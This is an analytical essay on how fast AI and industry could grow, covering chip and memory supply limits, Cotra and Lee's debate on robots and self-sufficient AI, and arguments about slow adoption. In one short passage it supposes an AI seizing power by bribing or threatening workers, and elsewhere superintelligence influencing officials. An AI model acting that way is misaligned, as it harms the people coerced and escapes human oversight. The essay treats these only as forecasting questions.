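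By one rough estimate, producing a gigawatt of AI chips each year takes 3.5 EUV machines. Perhaps 250 to 300 of the machines exist, and ASML is likely to add 50 to 100 a year. By the same estimate, there will be about 700 by 2030, which would require deliveries at the very top of that range. If all 700 were used for AI chips, they could produce 200 gigawatts a year. Adding another 700 at 50 to 100 a year would take seven to fourteen years.

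Those numbers are small compared with what Nesov's slow-learning AI would need. Nesov expects a leading model in 2031 to train on 10 gigawatts of chips. Speeding up that training a thousandfold would take 10 terawatts of chips, roughly three times the world's current average electricity generation. At 200 gigawatts a year, chipmakers would need fifty years to make that many chips, even if none wore out.

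The second part of the slowdown happens because chips wear out or become obsolete. If factories made 200 gigawatts of chips a year and owners retired them after five years, the total in use would climb to 1,000 gigawatts and stay there. Nesov expects production to become much harder to raise after 2028 or 2029, and retirements to start catching up with it around 2032. Nesov's forecast includes the resulting slowdown in model growth. The largest practical models grew from 2 trillion parameters in 2025 to 20 trillion in 2026, but the next tenfold increase would take two years and the one after that four.

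### New plants, better chips and other suppliers

One critic in the discussion thinks Nesov has mistaken a temporary shortage for a lasting one. In 2026 and 2027, TSMC is short of cleanroom space, the dust-free halls where it makes chips. But the company can see the demand and has time to build more for 2028 and 2029. Chips are also still improving, and new Nvidia designs are due in 2028. If Nvidia or TSMC fell behind, Google's chips and China's heavy investment would keep the overall trend going.

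Nesov answers that EUV machines limit production more than buildings do. Transistors have almost stopped shrinking, so each new generation of chips adds less computing power per area of silicon. Newer manufacturing processes also pass each wafer through the EUV machines more times, so making better chips uses more of the limited machine time.

This reply works well against the point about Google, which relies on TSMC and therefore on the same machines, but less well against the point about China. Export controls keep ASML's EUV machines out of China, so any EUV machines that Chinese companies developed would add to the supply that Nesov counts. Chipmakers could also get around the shortage by using older lithography machines. These can't make the most efficient chips, but production on them would be easier to expand, and a country with plenty of electricity could accept the chips' higher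 power use.

ASML's output isn't fixed either. The company might deliver fifty to a hundred machines a year if AI keeps growing roughly as people expect, but customers would order far more if robots could do most manual work. The specialised suppliers of mirrors, lasers and other parts for the machines would take years to expand, so Nesov's limit is quite convincing for the early 2030s. By 2040, the limit would depend on decisions that nobody has made yet.

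An exchange under *Slowdown After 2028* shows how much the timeline depends on assumed growth rates. One reader divided the growth of computing power into better chips, more chips and a larger share of chips going to AI. The share can't grow much further once AI uses nearly all the chips. The reader expected the other two to continue growing at about 1.2-fold and 1.3-fold a year, or 1.56-fold together, compared with Nesov's 1.4-fold. At that rate, another 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years instead of 22, a large slowdown in either case.

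### Memory for larger models

Memory chips could also limit growth. A model's parameters must be stored in fast memory beside the processors that use them. At one byte each, 10 trillion parameters take up 10 terabytes, about half of the up to 20 terabytes in one of Nvidia's current racks. The 2,000-trillion-parameter models that Nesov expects by 2032 would fill a hundred such racks at the same precision. Nvidia plans a 147-terabyte rack for 2028, mostly by linking more processors and stacking more memory on each one, so the memory industry would have to supply far more chips per rack.

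Memory supply was already a constraint in 2025. A reader of *Slowdown After 2028* thought AI was taking over TSMC's spare capacity only as fast as suppliers could produce memory and the packaging that joins it to the processors.

New racks also take a long time to reach users. Nesov estimates that cloud companies first offer a new system six to nine months after the first deliveries, and that a large AI company then needs another 12 to 18 months to install enough of it to serve all its customers. Until then, the company has to keep serving models small enough to fit in the memory of its older equipment. Memory can therefore limit the size of models even when the company has enough processors to train larger ones.

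### Whether better software could replace more chips

If training is slow because chips are limited, a method that needs a tenth of the calculations saves as much time as having ten times as many chips. The twenty-year path therefore also requires software progress to slow once growth in computing power does.

One argument is that limited chip supply would also slow progress in AI methods, because more than 90% of that progress depends on scale. Many methods are useful only in large models, or researchers can discover them only by running large experiments. Nesov adds that improvements often don't compound. If a farm grows ten times as many apples one year, ten times as many oranges the next and ten times as many pears the year after, it hasn't increased its fruit a thousandfold. Similarly, a method that makes 2024's models ten times cheaper to train may do nothing for the models of 2028.

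Someone who replied to Nesov's note doubts that this matters much in practice. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older design in 2017 and remains better at every larger scale. The same seems true of several later improvements, including using reinforcement learning to teach models to reason.

Nesov remarked that the transformer took more than sixty years to invent, so another fifteen without a comparable idea wouldn't be strange. A critic objected that nobody could have used a transformer sixty years ago, because computers were far too slow. This is a fair objection to the comparison, but it supports Nesov's larger claim, because if new ideas depend on having enough computing power, slower growth in computing power will delay them too.

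However, the best recent evidence indicates that software progress can speed up without faster growth in computing power. METR was confident that the acceleration it found at Anthropic in late 2025 didn't come from faster growth in training compute, according to a passage quoted in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026). But Anthropic's computing power was still growing quickly, and nobody has yet seen what happens when that growth stops. A reader of *Slowdown After 2028* guessed that if companies froze both their computing power and their hiring, the rate of progress in methods would halve in two or three years.

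Patel thinks AI can work on the problem directly. Developers could train an AI to find ways for a small model to reach a fixed standard with as little computing power as possible. The result is easy to grade, because the standard is how well the small model predicts text it hasn't seen. They could also train the AI to predict which improvements found in a model of 100 million parameters will still work at 10 billion. There seems to be plenty of room for improvement. The company Magic recently matched the best openly available base models (models that haven't yet had their final training) with half the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. That training run would cost about $500,000 today.

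A reader put Patel's case to Nesov, who replied that better judgement about research doesn't remove the delay, because a model still has to wait for the next round of training to fully absorb its ideas, however good they are. This addresses the suggestion that cleverer AI would need fewer rounds, but not the possibility that each round could become much shorter. If savings like Magic's carried over to the largest models, training time could fall tenfold or a hundredfold years before any robot built a chip factory. Nesov's case therefore depends on savings found in small models mostly failing in big ones, and the evidence on that is mixed.

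Other sceptics don't rely on a chip shortage. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, because each improvement is harder to find than the last. If he is right, software progress could stay fast by ordinary standards without producing the burst that Nesov gives even odds of happening by 2032.

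### Could chip production double every year?

Ten one-year doublings would require chip production to also double every year, and readers of Binder's first post on the industrial explosion questioned whether it could. One had assumed that advanced chips would be the main obstacle to doubling all physical capital, and that doubling their production every year would be difficult with today's technology. That reader still expected a fairly fast industrial explosion, but thought the chip problem deserved a proper study.

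Binder replied that chips wouldn't hold back an economy already arranged for rapid growth. Chips make up a small part of its capital, so builders could compensate for slow construction by starting more plants. If the economy doubled every year and a chip plant took three years to open, builders would need to start enough plants to meet eight times current demand. Data centres account for only about 0.5% of production in Binder's fastest-growing economy, so even eight times that share would be 4%.

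The reader wasn't persuaded that money could expand such a complicated industry so fast. Mirror-makers have to expand before ASML can deliver more machines, and ASML has to deliver them before a new plant can make chips. If each of the three steps took two years and waited for the one before it, the first extra chips would arrive after six years. Once all three were expanding together, production could double annually. Long construction times would therefore mainly delay the first doubling, unless companies began expanding well before they needed the chips.

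The reader also suggested that chips might become the limit later, at the fourth doubling instead of the first. The early doublings do have some slack, since robot-makers could outbid phone companies for chips and use older chips for motors and sensors. Binder hadn't studied the transition from today's economy in detail and was sceptical that chips would limit it, but accepted that a shortage might not show up in the model because it groups chips into a broader industry.

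Running robots would take little of the chip supply. In Binder's central estimate, one server draws about 12 kilowatts and can supply the computing for about 130 workers. A hundred gigawatts of new chips, half of what 700 EUV machines could make in a year, would run some eight million servers, enough to replace about a billion workers. If the AI needed ten times as much computing power per worker, the same chips would still be enough to replace about a hundred million, many more than the number of robots anyone expects factories to build in the first few years. A chip shortage on the scale that Nesov predicts would slow the training of better AI much more than the spread of robots that already worked.

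## Cotra and Lee: from a working robot to hundreds of millions

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 interview in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about how soon anyone will build a robot good enough for general work, and about how much would follow once someone does. Lee is a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots and now publishes the newsletter Understanding AI. They are arguing over a single milestone, which Cotra calls self-sufficient AI.

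### What self-sufficient AI would have to do

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, defines the milestone by imagining that everyone on Earth suddenly died. AI is self-sufficient if the systems left behind, with their chips, robots, factories and power stations, could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely. She proposed this in January because she thought "AGI" had become too vague to forecast, as some people were already applying the term to a model that couldn't run a vending machine at a profit.

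Just to keep running, the AI systems would have to repair power lines, replace worn-out chips and maintain the buildings that house them. To grow, they might first make their software more efficient, so that more copies could run on the same chips. Once those gains ran out, they would need to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, print chips and build new power stations. Over many doublings, they would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials and invent technology that people don't have.

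AI that could run a power station doesn't count towards the milestone while people still run all the power stations. But Cotra expects regulation, culture and physical obstacles to delay adoption within the AI industry by no more than a couple of years once the capabilities exist, because AI companies are eager to automate and could take over the work of suppliers who aren't. She also assumes that earlier AI systems would have automated much of the supply chain by then.

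### Two forecasts and a third number

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten, by early 2036. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median is fifty years, with a 10–20% chance that it never happens. Both count from 2026, not from the arrival of AGI, so neither forecast measures how long a take-off would last.

Nobody has yet built a robot with all the abilities of a human body. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from the first such prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired robots. This estimate is separate from his forecast, but the two are easy to confuse.

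Ten to twenty years is a surprisingly short time to go from a working robot to hundreds of millions. If manufacturers started with a thousand of these robots, they would need about 17 doublings to reach 100 million and 20 to reach a billion, so the number of robots would have to double every six to fourteen months. That is about as fast as Davidson and Hadshar expect. Lee's median is much later than Cotra's mainly because he expects a long wait for the prototype and doubts that robots will soon take over the last parts of every job.

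Cotra's forecast also requires fewer robots, because she thinks millions of bodies could sustain an AI population of reasonable size. Reaching three million takes five to eight fewer doublings than reaching Lee's range, so at one doubling a year, this difference alone would account for five to eight years.

### Bad bodies or bad brains

Lee thinks today's humanoids are far worse than people at handling objects. A human hand has a huge number of touch sensors and can move very precisely. Dancing is fairly easy for robots, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force. Alex Zhou, who runs the Chinese robot-hand maker LinkerBot, says the hand is many times harder to build than the rest of a humanoid, according to Spider's Web's *Słaby punkt robotów namierzony. Wszyscy patrzą na głowę, a chodzi o dłonie* (2026).

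Cotra answers that companies already make humanoids by the thousand, and that these robots aren't very useful mainly because the AI controlling them isn't good enough. If she is right, better software could make existing bodies useful, and today's growth in production is the start of the relevant trend. If Lee is right, the experience factories are gaining is with the wrong kind of robot.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks makes the most detailed case for Lee's side in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. Tesla and the robot company Figure plan to train humanoids on videos of people using their hands, hoping to repeat the success of AI that learned speech, images and language from huge amounts of data. Brooks replies that in all three cases, engineers already knew how to record the right information and put it into a useful form. Telephone companies, for example, had worked out which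 parts of a voice signal a listener needs. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch.

A hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, with around a thousand at each fingertip. In an experiment that Brooks describes, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she dropped matches and took four times as long.

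The experiment shows how much people rely on touch, but the woman still lit the match, though she had never practised without being able to feel. A reader told Brooks about someone born without a sense of touch who lives independently and holds a job. Brooks answered that she couldn't do factory work at normal speed, or find the right object in a bag by feel. Another reader suggested that robots could make up for poor touch with other sensors, as self-driving cars do with radar. Brooks doesn't object to that, and says his argument is against learning from ordinary video alone. So his essay is stronger as a criticism of two companies' training methods than as evidence that robots will lack dexterity for decades. He also runs a company that sells wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids for investors' money.

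One way to test whether a robot is limited by its body or its software is to let people control it. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) set three models of two-armed robot 18 physical tasks, including hanging up mugs, capping a pen and plugging in a charger. Expert operators, moving a matching pair of arms that the robot copied, succeeded every time. The best of ten AI systems succeeded in 12.8% of its trials. It stacked bowls in six attempts out of ten but never managed the mugs, the pen or the charger.

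This is good evidence for Cotra's view, since the bodies were the same and only the controller changed. Brooks notes that remote operators usually get little sense of touch from a robot, so these tasks apparently need less touch than his argument suggests. But the AI systems learned from demonstrations by human operators, so the test could only include tasks that an operator could do with those arms. It doesn't show how many jobs in a mine or a chip plant the arms can't do.

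Results with more human-like hands are also poor. On the 30 tasks in *Evo-DexBench* (2026), the best system succeeded 24.4% of the time. *HandsOn* (2026) suggests that a model can be excellent at intellectual work and still be unable to do manual tasks such as hammering in a nail. OpenAI's GPT-6 controlled simulated robot hands and completed 29 of 660 trials, although 260 trials ended because the model reached its command limit.

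Small changes in the surroundings cause many of the failures. In *X2Real* (2026), one system's success rate in simulated tabletop tasks fell from 53.9% to 34.3% when testers varied the scenes, and most systems almost never completed tasks such as driving a screw. People barely notice a different background, so this looks like a problem with the robots' software.

Robots can learn from people much better than these averages suggest. The system in *Dexterous Point Policy* (2026) learned from human demonstrations to pick up and place objects with a robot hand. It succeeded in 81.7% of attempts, and in 76.7% when the objects were new to it. Two earlier methods trained on the same demonstrations succeeded in less than 5%, so better methods can get far more out of the same data. However, the test objects included a towel and a teddy bear, which are easier to handle than a match.

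### Robots that last

A skilful robot is still useless to a factory if it keeps breaking, for example because the motor in its elbow wears out every week. Lee contrasts a human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days.

Cotra asks whether forecasters should just extrapolate once everyone agrees that the robot bodies are good enough and production is doubling every year. Lee accepts that costs fall predictably as production grows, but he doesn't think reliability improves the same way. Brooks's experience with robot hands supports Lee. Most industrial robots still use two parallel fingers or suction cups, because nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work.

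Durability limits the number of robots in use, as it does for chips. Steady production of ten million robots a year would support 100 million robots if each lasted ten years, 10 million if each lasted one year, and only about 190,000 if each lasted a week. Repairs would raise the last figure, but self-sufficient AI would need robots to do them, and replacing a motor requires dexterous hands.

Lee allows that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if people redesigned machines with bigger knobs. If an AI economy needed only a thousand humanoids, it could also keep replacing robots that broke down every week. But Cotra estimates millions of robots, which is too many to replace that often, so reliability matters in her forecast as well.

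### Delivery robots and driverless taxis

Six years before the interview, Lee visited George Mason University in Virginia to see Starship Technologies' delivery robots, which were boxes on wheels that carried lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere, but they still aren't. Lee can't say exactly why, but he suspects reliability problems, maintenance work and thin profits together.

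Starship's fleet grew from 127 robots in 2018 to 2,414 at the end of 2025, according to Realtid's *Robot med sex hjul levererar pizza billigare än människor*. It doubled every 20 months. At that pace, the 17 to 20 doublings in Lee's robot forecast would take 28 to 33 years, so his own best example suggests that 10 to 20 years is optimistic.

In June 2026, Starship Technologies (2026) announced that it was leaving American campuses and moving more than 1,200 robots to grocery delivery. Its chief executive said that campus work is seasonal and depends on contracts, while people buy groceries all year (Food On Demand, *Starship CEO Explains Decision to Halt U.S. University Operations*). The company says its robots deliver groceries for $3–4 less than couriers do and make about a fifth of all grocery deliveries in Finland. It had a working robot for eight years before settling on this business.

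Starship's fleet could now grow faster. It had more than 3,000 robots in June, and wallstreetONLINE's *Lieferroboter trotzen Schnee, Eis und dem Fachkräftemangel* gives the company's target as 12,000 by 2027. To reach that even by the end of 2027, the fleet would have to grow more than twice as fast as before.

Lee's other example is Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Ten years ago, he recalls, its software handled 99% of situations correctly, and people tried but failed to predict when it would reach 99.99%. That improvement means removing 99 of every 100 remaining errors, and rarer errors are harder to find and practise on. Cotra sees self-driving cars as another case where the software was the limit. She expects future AI to cope with rare cases by learning quickly, so that it does an unfamiliar task badly at first but not disastrously.

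A robot in a fenced-off factory can learn that way because dropping a part does little harm. Waymo's history is a pessimistic guide to factory work because a car can't safely learn that way on a public road. It is a better guide to tasks where a single mistake can do serious damage, such as maintaining a power grid.

Waymo's robotaxis now work, so its growth also shows how quickly a proven robot can spread. In October 2025, one of its chief executives said it would provide a million rides a week by the end of 2026, according to Observer's *Waymo Co-CEO Tekedra Mawakana on What’s Next* (2025). By September 2026 it was providing a little over half that, according to UA.News' *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027*. In California, weekly rides reached 357,000 that month, 50% more than a year earlier. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026)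 notes that ridership had dipped over the summer, when Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months.

Growing 50% a year means doubling about every 20 months. Waymo plans to grow much faster. Ramirez reports in *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* that the company has about 4,000 cars and wants 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, which would require the fleet to double every six months. If Waymo succeeds, it will show that a robot can spread quickly once its software works, even after a decade of delays.

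### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know things about particular machines that aren't written in any manual, such as which settings prevent which fault.

Cotra replies that companies would train AI on this knowledge because automating the work would be profitable, and that very capable AI could rediscover much of it through reading and efficient experiments. Her ten-year forecast assumes that companies automate physical work and software at the same time, so AI would learn alongside the experts while they were still working.

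Lee wasn't sure that automating a chip plant would be so profitable, because it would save wages but might not make chips any faster. Cotra thought the profit would come from building more plants, since AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make. Clara Collier, the interviewer, added that American plants struggle to find trained staff. Lee agreed that more plants would be valuable, but suggested that the unwritten knowledge itself might be what makes them so hard to build outside Taiwan. He accepted that companies will try to automate the tasks that hold up production.

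Cotra's first reply is convincing for chip plants but weaker for their suppliers' suppliers. Collier pointed out that the supply chain includes thousands of components, some too minor for anyone to bother training an AI to make. Because self-sufficiency means surviving without any people, one missing skill could eventually stop everything. Cotra relies on general-purpose robots to fill those gaps. She compares them to language models, which learned to code, write essays and answer history questions at around the same time because developers trained them on a broad range of text.

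### The last one per cent

Lee expects specialised robots to do 95–99% of many jobs while people do the rest, such as carrying parts to a machine that is bolted to the floor, or fixing it. Other work, such as climbing telephone poles, logging forests and pulling cables through crawl spaces, is scattered across the world. If a mine in Chile supplies something essential and its robots can't handle one task, a person has to be at that mine to do it.

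Work spread over many sites needs more people than the same hours of work in one place. Suppose that keeping AI running requires 20 million workers, and that robots take over 99% of the work. The remaining 1% would be full-time work for 200,000 people. But if it were spread over two million sites that each needed someone nearby, it would still require two million people.

Waymo has the same problem. Its remote staff helped cars about four times per 100 rides in California last summer. The rate per mile didn't improve from one quarter to the next, so twice as much driving would need about twice as much help. Waymo also needs depot workers to charge and maintain the cars. Starship has done better. Its staff step in about 87% less often per kilometre than they used to.

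Cotra therefore suggests weaker milestones based on how many people an AI economy would still need and how skilled they would have to be. She guesses that today's AI depends on tens of millions of people. One of her examples has millions of robots and only a few thousand people, who wear cameras and earpieces and do whatever the AI tells them. Lee thinks AI could direct a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could replace everyone, but that it would take far more than thousands of workers, perhaps tens of millions.

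The number of workers an AI would need matters for Cotra's main concern, whether AI could seize power. An AI could bribe or threaten a few hundred workers, but if it needed ten million, it would depend on the cooperation of much of society.

The last 1% matters much less for industrial growth. If robots did 99% of every job, the same number of workers could support a hundred times as much production, or between six and seven doublings. Lee expects companies to expand in roughly this way, with people and robots working together. His forecast of fifty years to self-sufficient AI therefore allows for a very large industrial expansion long before then.

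### Machines more like bacteria

Cotra thinks AI might become self-sufficient without humanoid robots. Superintelligent systems in a data centre could direct people and robots in biology laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. In her January post, she imagines AI eventually running inside bacteria-like machines that reproduce within hours using common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

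Lee's own argument about repair makes this route more attractive, because living cells, unlike steel, repair themselves. But he compares the task to building an artificial bird. Aircraft outperform birds in some ways, yet engineers are far from making a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch. He expects sufficiently intelligent AI would find a solution, though it might take decades to develop.

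Neither Cotra nor Lee puts a probability on this route, though Cotra says it is hard to justify a very low one. They disagree about how quickly an intelligence far beyond the best humans could invent radically new technology, and progress in humanoid robots can't settle that disagreement.

### What would change their minds

For the robot route, Cotra wants to see graphs of how fast robot hands are improving and how fast companies are making humanoids. She also wants to know whether anyone could build an excellent hand for $100 million. If so, the remaining problem is cost, which usually falls with experience. If not, engineers are still missing something basic. She would move her forecast later if robots stopped getting better at coping with small changes in their surroundings.

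She also wants a map of everything that goes into producing AI, from mines to TSMC's plants, showing which tasks people do and which machines do. On her timeline, the human share should shrink noticeably within the next few years. She doesn't mind whether specialised or humanoid robots take over the work.

The kind of robot matters to Lee. He expects specialised robots to improve whether or not he is right, so their progress wouldn't change his view. Rapid progress in robotics with few humanoids would suggest to him that people will remain essential. A rapid rise in the number of humanoids would be a sign that he is wrong, even if they weren't very good. He will also watch what humanoids can do, what they cost and how easily owners can repair them.

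Some of these signs have begun to appear. Shipments of humanoids are rising fast, but few do factory work. Alwakeel News' *روبوت Neo يطوّر يدًا روبوتية بقدرات تقترب من اليد البشرية* reports that the Neo humanoid's new hand can move in 25 independent ways and has its motors in the arm to keep the fingers light, but that controlling its grip on fragile objects remains difficult. Competition between Chinese suppliers is making such hands cheaper. But Wang (2026), in *Robot hands get cheaper, but factories still want proof*, reports that developers have yet to show the hands can do industrial work reliably at a competitive cost. If they do and employers start using humanoids for a growing share of jobs, Lee thinks robots could take over the remaining work within a decade or so.

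## AI as Normal Technology and the economists: adoption and tasks that resist automation

Lee expects a long wait because good robots are hard to build. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's large economic effects will take decades even if AI keeps improving quickly, because companies, professions and governments are slow to reorganise around a new technology.

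*AI as Normal Technology* uses "normal" to mean that AI will resemble electricity or the internet, which changed most of the economy, but gradually and under human control. The paper presents this as a median expectation and gives no probabilities. It also leaves out military AI, a large omission for a forecast of industrial growth, because *AI 2027* and Binder both rely on rivalry between countries to keep the number of factories growing.

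### From a new method to a changed workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor split the path from research to economic change into four stages. The examples in this table come from Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Stage | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Large language models | Computing costs, and researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Product | An AI code editor | Rare but costly errors, and knowledge that nobody has written down |
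| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | The time it takes to learn what a tool does well and badly |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Changes to organisations, jobs and laws |

Better methods directly speed up only the first stage. A hospital can't use a new model until someone builds it into a product, and the developers won't find many of the product's faults until hospitals use it. Each round of use and repair takes time, however capable the model is.

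Safety concerns slow the product stage most where mistakes do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier collected about fifty uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do or what will happen to them, such as whether someone will commit a crime. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, shows why users are cautious. It seemed accurate when its maker, Epic, tested it, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis, so it partly relied on doctors having spotted the problem first.

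AI also has to learn from use. A chess program can practise against itself and become superhuman in hours, but driverless cars took two decades because their developers couldn't safely let them make mistakes on a large scale. Much of an organisation's knowledge is in its employees' heads, so AI may have to learn it separately in each industry, or even each company. New knowledge about medicine or economic policy often requires experiments on people, which Narayanan and Kapoor think societies will and should limit.

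Laws limit how quickly organisations may adopt a product that works. The United States regulates medical devices, and the EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk AI. Institutions can also fail to modernise for reasons that have little to do with technology. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century equipment despite the obvious drawbacks.

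These limits apply unevenly to industry. A mine staffed only by robots would endanger fewer people than a hospital, so safety regulators would have less reason to restrict it. But it would still need land, water and a power line, and authorities could refuse any of these and neighbours could object.

### How factories adopted the electric motor

The main historical evidence for a long delay is the electrification of American factories. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David (1990) compared it with the spread of computers in the 1980s, when productivity growth was disappointing. He suggested that an observer in 1900 could have said that dynamos (electric generators) were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics".

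According to David's figures, which Faster, Please! repeats in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, only 3% of homes had electric light in about 1900, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery.

A steam-powered factory was built around its engine, which turned long iron shafts under the ceiling of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, so the machines had to stand in rows beside the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even if workers were using only a few machines, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, traces how electricity replaced this system:

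| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1882 | Thomas Edison begins selling electric power |
| 1883 | A factory probably uses an electric motor for the first time |
| 1885 | The first reliable motors of more than one horsepower go on sale |
| 1895 | A single motor drives 1,200 looms in a Connecticut mill, through the old shafts and belts |
| About 1900 | Steam still provides around 80% of the power for machinery |
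| 1920 | Electricity has overtaken steam |
| 1929 | Electric motors provide about 78% |

The early electric motors changed little, because owners attached them to the existing shafts. Larger gains came when engineers gave machines their own motors and owners could arrange them in the order that production needed. Output per hour of work grew 1.3% a year before 1919 and 3.1% a year afterwards. Devine's figures show that between 1919 and 1929 factory output rose 64%, while hours worked fell 5% and capital rose only 8%.

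Electricity therefore took 37 years to go from its first factory to overtaking steam. But part of that time passed while the technology was still improving. The motors available before 1885 were too weak for most machinery, and in 1891 steam was still cheaper for factories that used a lot of power, so their owners had good reason to wait. Forecasts that start at AGI assume a technology that already works at a competitive cost, which removes that part of the delay.

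Most factories in an industrial explosion would also be new. In 1900, the owner of a steam-powered factory in good condition had to give up part of its value to rebuild it for electricity. If industry doubled every year, half of all factories would be less than a year old, and their builders could design them around robots from the start. Someone would still have to discover the best design, which took decades of experiments in the case of electric motors. AI could propose layouts much faster than the engineers of 1900 did, but it would have to run some of them to learn which worked.

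### Whether the fastest adopters set the pace

The *AI 2027* team argue in the AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), that the most aggressive adopters determine how fast AI spreads, and that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most cautious. Hospitals may be slow to buy prediction tools, but one study found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without involving their hospitals.

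The adopters that matter most in *AI 2027* are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and already use their own models in research. If they built superintelligence, it could help them overcome other obstacles, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape. The AI Futures Project also denies that learning from experience has a fixed speed. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of occasional practice, so AI that learned as efficiently as people wouldn't need decades. The team concedes that AI faces more barriers in industry, especially where someone has to build robots and refit factories.

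Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their guide that deployment is different from diffusion. A company can make a model available to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but that doesn't show how many use it or what for. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason before they answer, less than 1% of users chose them on any given day. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. The 76% figure for "clinical decisions" is much higher, probably because that term covers many smaller questions.

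Slow adopters limit industrial growth only if the fast ones depend on them. Suppose 1% of industry is fully automated and doubles its output every year, while the output of the other 99% stays the same. The automated part would overtake the rest in less than seven years, or in a little over three if it started at 10%. Surveys of average use can't rule this out, because nearly every company could accurately report no change at first.

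The automated part would still need land, grid connections and suppliers, and would attract more opposition as it grew. In *AI 2027*, governments deal with this by creating special economic zones. Weinberg, in *Is runaway AI coming in years or decades?*, expects a political backlash as people lose jobs and see more humanoid robots and factories without staff. Military rivalry would push governments the other way, and Weinberg isn't sure which pressure would be stronger.

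Binder thinks regulation would slow the build-up without stopping it, since investors who couldn't build in one US state could build in another. The effect on growth depends on whether the delay happens once or recurs. A three-year ban would prevent three doublings, leaving industry at an eighth of the size it would otherwise have reached by a given date, but growth could then resume at the old rate. A rule that kept every finished plant closed for two years of inspections would reduce the growth rate itself. In the formula for construction delays, with *k* at 0.8, adding two years to a half-year delay lowers growth from 0.59 to 0.34 a year and lengthens the doubling time from fourteen months to two years.

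Binder also doubts that electricity is the right comparison. AGI could do a job much as a person does, so its spread might look more like the arrival of skilled workers than the spread of cars or trains. An employer doesn't have to redesign a factory to hire another welder. The argument works well for software that runs on computers a company already owns and for robots that fit existing workstations. It works less well for large gains like those from electrification, which came from changing the factory.

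### What the two groups agree on

In November 2025, the two groups published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply.

Both groups expect AI to behave broadly like a normal technology until strong AGI exists. When AI automates one task, people move to another, and industries hand over work slowly as they come to trust the systems. Both agree that if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within ten years, the effects would not be normal, because it would be better than people at switching to new tasks.

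The decades of change that *AI as Normal Technology* predicts start from today's AI, not from strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor don't estimate how long industry would take to change after strong AGI, which they consider too far off to plan for. They disagree with the *AI 2027* team mainly about how anyone could build it. The *AI 2027* team expects it to come from automated research inside AI companies, while Narayanan and Kapoor think it would need long experience in the real world. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least fifty years. If they are right, much of the slow adoption would happen before strong AGI, and the period after it could be fairly short.

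The statement also predicted that AI might match experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, yet still fail to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. Early 2029 would probably look much like 2025, with most people still in work and AI unable to discover new science independently. The prediction about science now looks wrong, at least for mathematics, where AI systems have since produced original proofs on long-standing open problems, as Binder notes. The *AI 2027* forecasters, whose medians for strong AGI were then 2030, 2033 and 2035, have since moved their forecasts for automated research much earlier.

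Narayanan has kept to the framework but now states its main exception more prominently. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) argues that the framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern, though no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. A footnote in the 2025 guide had already said that the whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happened. *At a glance* (Narayanan and Kapoor) lists an August 2026 essay on two case studies, which concludes that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. That is compatible with METR's evidence from Anthropic, where AI had sped up research a great deal but people still made the most important contributions.

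### Amodei's five limits

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes a position between the two groups in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). The essay imagines millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, and asks how much the extra intelligence would achieve when other things are scarce. Amodei lists five limits, all of which also apply to industry:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells divide at their own pace, and a furnace takes time to heat up.
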